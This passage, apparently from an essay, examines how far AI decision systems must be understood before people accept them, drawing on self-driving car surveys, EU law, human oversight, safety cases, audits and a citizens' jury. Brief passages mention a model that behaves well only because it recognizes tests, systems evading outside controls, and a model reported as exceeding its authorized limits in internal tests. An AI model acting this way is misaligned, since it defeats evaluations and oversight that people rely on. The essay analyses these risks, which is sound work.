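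Participants also rated each risk on nine scales, and the only two that concerned understanding were about how precisely scientists and the people exposed know the risk. This means knowing how many people a technology will hurt, which doesn't require knowing how it works. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that dread had more influence than in 1978. If that holds for AI, giving claimants a way to refuse the payments agent may do more to make it acceptable than research that makes it less mysterious.

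### How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China to infer how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars should be. One group rated how acceptable various death rates from human driving were, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The other group rated the same death rates from self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the death rates that a given share of each group would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, added 549 people in South Korea.

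| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Acceptable to half of participants, with human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable to half of participants, with self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Averaged over different levels of acceptance, participants wanted self-driving cars to cause 5.5 times fewer deaths than human drivers in South Korea and 4.7 times fewer in China. For injuries, the figures were 4.0 and 2.4.

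The absolute numbers are hard to take literally. Half of the Chinese participants would not accept human driving until the roads were about 90 times safer, yet people in China go out in traffic every day. Liu and colleagues argue that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel. The comparison between human and self-driving cars is probably more reliable, since a tendency to demand too much safety from both would largely cancel out.

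In a study of why people demand more of self-driving cars, 292 Chinese students imagined a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car. Both had the average safety record of human drivers. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, and their lower trust in it accounted for this statistically, while fear and dread did not. This doesn't prove that distrust came first, because a student who disliked the risk might also have reported less trust.

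Another possible reason is that most people think they drive unusually well. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, analyzed answers from 1,745 Americans. The median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. Someone who believes this has good reason to refuse a car that is only 10% safer than average, because it would seem to raise her risk to:

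0.90 / 0.34 ≈ 2.6 times its present level

Only 11% of participants would ride in such a car. In a further experiment, 1,925 participants wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own driving. This half then rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human drivers, but didn't demand detectably less of self-driving cars. Overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the higher standard for self-driving cars.

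Shariff and colleagues attribute the high standard to psychological biases and warn that it could lead to avoidable deaths. They cite a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But a high standard can also be a sensible response to poor evidence. Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the cars should be perhaps ten times safer than the average human driver because companies can't anticipate every strange event on the road. If a company estimates that its car is ten times safer and is wrong by a factor of five, the car is still twice as safe as a human driver.

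Under Koopman's argument, the benefits office could demand a very low error rate from an agent it understands poorly and accept a somewhat higher one from an agent whose failures it can predict. None of these surveys tested whether people would accept more errors in return for better understanding, for example by offering them a slightly less safe car whose engineers could explain every crash.

Some driverless cars may already be as safe as participants wanted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The injury figure makes them about 5.3 times as safe (1 / 0.19), more than participants in either country demanded for injuries. Waymo (2026) claims 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries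 over more than 170 million miles.

Few Americans seem to know or believe this. In May 2026, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reported that 7% of 1,112 adults thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than a car with an average driver, while 65% thought the opposite. The poll came before the IIHS study but after Waymo had published its own figures, and only 4% of respondents had ever ridden in a driverless car. A company can therefore meet the public's standard without the public noticing. More dangerously, people may come to tolerate a bad system because they haven't heard what it does. People who fear a driverless taxi can take another taxi, but the cleaner can't take her claim to another office.

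### What the law requires people to understand

Laws can protect the cleaner whether or not the public has heard of the agent. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The table compares three of the Act's articles with a ruling on automated credit checks and the American military's policy on autonomous weapons.

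| Rule | Who must understand | What they must understand | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organization that uses the system | How to interpret its output, how accurate it is, and what risks its makers know of or could foresee | How often it succeeds and where it will fail |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its abilities and limits, well enough to notice trouble, overrule it or stop it | Mainly where it will fail |
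| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Why it made one decision |
| EU Court of Justice, case C-203/22 | A person whom an automated decision seriously affects | Which of her data the system used, and how | Why it made one decision |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Commanders, operators and the officials who approve weapons | How the weapon performs in realistic conditions, and how to control it | How often it succeeds and where it will fail |

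None of these rules requires anyone to trace a calculation through a model or guarantee what the model will do in every case. Lawmakers had a practical reason not to require this, since a rule demanding a full account of a language model's inner workings would ban language models from the decisions it covered. Some people would like such a ban, but the EU chose to regulate these uses instead.

European officials also have longer to prepare now. Under the original law, the duties for systems like the payments agent were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, an office could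 run its agent without meeting Articles 13 and 14, although data protection law already applies.

The court's ruling of February 2025 shows what that law can require. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. She wanted to know why, and the court held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she should see.

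The office could answer the cleaner in the same way by moving one payday in her file, although this wouldn't reveal why the date affected the agent's decision. The ruling doesn't make clear whether such an answer would be enough. If the agent's refusals changed in no pattern anyone could describe, the office couldn't honestly explain them, and it probably couldn't lawfully let the agent decide alone. A right to an explanation therefore indirectly limits how opaque a system can be.

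The law here requires more explanation than many citizens might. According to HERC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, most jurors in Manchester and Coventry thought automated decisions generally needed no explanation in situations where people wouldn't usually explain their own.

Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department last revised in January 2023, is less specific. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test such weapons in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons or specify how much judgment is appropriate. A commander might exercise it by approving each target, or by choosing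 the area and time in which the weapon may attack anything that matches a description.

Vague words such as "appropriate" let one rule cover many systems. Courts and regulators can define them more precisely, but this takes years, and a later ruling on what the office should have known does little to help a claimant who has already lost her home.

### Human oversight as a substitute for understanding

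Article 14 and the Pentagon's directive both rely on a person to make up for what people don't understand about the machine. This approach is popular, as the polls on medical scans showed. It also has advantages, since an official can phone the cleaner, learn something that isn't in the file, and make an exception that no test would have anticipated.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He found evidence suggesting that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as telling an algorithm's good advice from bad. He also found that the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because an official is supposedly there to catch the mistakes.

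The official with 400 drafts a day is a good example. If the agent is wrong about 2.45% of them, she receives about ten wrong drafts. Suppose that a proper check takes six minutes and reveals half of the mistakes. In eight hours she can check 80 drafts, or a fifth of the total. If she picks them at random, the number of mistakes she finds is:

10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

The other nine letters go out with her signature. To do much better, she would need to know where the agent tends to fail, so that she could choose which drafts to check. Human oversight therefore replaces some understanding of the system, but depends on that understanding at least as much.

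The official may also take the blame for the nine mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the public discussion was about their errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

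A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators had found that she was streaming a television show on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car drive itself for hours, which people are known to do badly.

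In the Danish experiment, having a physician responsible mattered more to people than an explanation or better performance. But if the physician lacks the time or information to catch mistakes, her responsibility gives patients someone to blame without making them safer.

Green still allows for human oversight, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports their oversight plan. He thinks the public should then be able to review the plan and reject it. The office could provide some of this evidence by testing its officials with planted mistakes. A defender of the existing rules could answer that even weak oversight catches some mistakes. The officials here do catch one in ten, but the office should then describe the agent as deciding claims with occasional human checks, which is much harder to get the public to approve.

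### The developer's judgement

The company that built the agent knows the most about it and can act fastest, which is a good reason to let it set the required level of understanding. One way to make the company show its reasoning is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

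The main claim for the payments agent might be that it will wrongly stop fewer than one payment in 1,000 in this city over the next year. That could depend on five smaller claims:

- The test claims resemble the claims the agent will receive.
- The agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use.
- The payment software holds every refusal for two weeks.
- Officials find most of the wrong refusals in that time.
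- Somebody will notice if employers change how they pay people.

Writing these down helps because critics can attack each one. It also reveals how quickly doubts add up. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

A good safety case therefore includes separate lines of argument, so that one false claim doesn't ruin the whole.

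How much a developer must understand about a system depends on how it argues that the system is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several arguments that developers of advanced AI could make. They could argue that a system is incapable of causing a disaster, which requires thorough tests of what it can do. They could argue that outside controls would stop it, which requires knowledge of the controls and of how the system might evade them. Or they could argue that the system could do great harm but can be trusted not to. This last argument requires the most knowledge of how the model works internally, because a model that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them. A developer with poor interpretability tools would do better to rely on controls.

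A detailed safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently led the work on a safety case that should have identified the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. Many of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft that had flown for over 30 years must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and were less inclined to look for the fault.

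Developers sometimes decide that their own systems aren't ready. On 28 September 2026, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits. OpenAI could hold the model back without knowing why it exceeded those limits, and a company that insisted on a full explanation first might have released it in the meantime. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose what counted as passing and stood to earn money from a release, so although the decision is a good sign about this model, it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

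The same year, a developer and its customer publicly disagreed about who should decide. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. In a statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei wrote that the best current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work on making them more reliable.

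The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. The department then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

By their own accounts, the two sides disagreed about who could forbid a use of the models, but hardly at all about what the models should do at the time. The department's argument has some force, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier's veto. Anthropic argued that a maker who knows its product will fail at a task shouldn't sell it for that purpose, and most people would accept this from a company that makes brakes. Neither side based its case on whether anyone could explain the models.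 Amodei's main objection was that they were unreliable, so it could weaken as the models improve, even if they remain just as hard to explain.

### Auditors

An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to hope for a good result, but often has trouble getting the facts. For its study of driverless cars, IIHS needed only the simplest kind of understanding, how often the cars crash, and even that took a great deal of work. American companies must report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

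The crash reports also weren't comparable with human drivers' reports. Companies had reported incidents as small as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people report only about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to have reported. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, so the average of 68% overstates the reduction in San Francisco. IIHS concluded that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

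Auditors also answer only the questions that the law or their client puts to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of another, the first group's ratio is 0.6. This ratio can show a large difference between groups, but the auditor doesn't have to find out what causes it or whether the tool picks good employees. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found only 18 published audits. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers could decide for themselves whether it covered their tools.

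California took a lighter approach to the most capable models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. The version passed in 2025 didn't require them to hire an auditor. An audit for the benefits office would have to cover more than either law does, because the cleaner's problem isn't defined by sex or race and is too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

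### Citizens who have heard the evidence

An auditor can measure an error rate but has no special authority to say which error rate is acceptable. A citizens' jury might have that authority. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a national jury that considered when, if ever, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Organizers invited 6,000 random households and chose 30 people who resembled the population in age, education and other ways. Over 18 days in 2023, the jurors studied the subject online, questioned experts, and met in Sydney for three days to write their recommendations. Each recommendation needed the support of 24 jurors.

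All but two of the 15 recommendations were unanimous. Several of them set conditions that a system would have to meet:

- It must perform at least as well as current health care practice.
- Its developer must tell the regulator its purpose, effectiveness, training data, flaws and limits.
- Independent researchers must check the evidence for it, and tests must reflect real clinical practice.
- Health care workers must have training in the system before they use it.
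- Monitoring and reporting of its results, including bad ones, must be mandatory.

Most of this concerns how often a system succeeds and where it will fail. In their notes, for example, the jurors mentioned AI models that can detect strokes caused by blockages in large blood vessels but not small ones, and wanted clinicians to know about such limits. They came closest to asking how a system works inside when they recommended that health services consider open source software, partly to make its inner workings transparent. But publishing a model's parameters doesn't explain them, so open source would reduce secrecy much more than opacity.

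The jurors were satisfied with a system as good as current practice, while people in the driving surveys wanted cars to be several times safer than human drivers. The jurors may have been less demanding because they had time to study the evidence, or because they assumed that a doctor would check the result. The methods also differed, since the jurors agreed on a written sentence and the survey respondents rated death rates. Nobody has put both groups through the same exercise, so the comparison doesn't show that deliberation lowers people's standards.

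Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the jurors may have been unusually civic-minded. Only 109 eligible people, or 1.8% of the households invited, responded. The four experts whose videos the jurors watched are also among the study's authors, although each expert's draft went to the other three for review. The jurors didn't say how much worse a system could acceptably do for some patients if it matched current practice on average. Their recommendations leave hard choices like this to the independent body they proposed, which would have a chair from outside the health system and manage a national charter for health care AI.

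If the benefits office convened its own jury, it would also have to think about whom to invite. About 5% of its claimants have several employers, so a random group of 30 claimants has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of including none of them. A jury without such a claimant might never ask about paydays.
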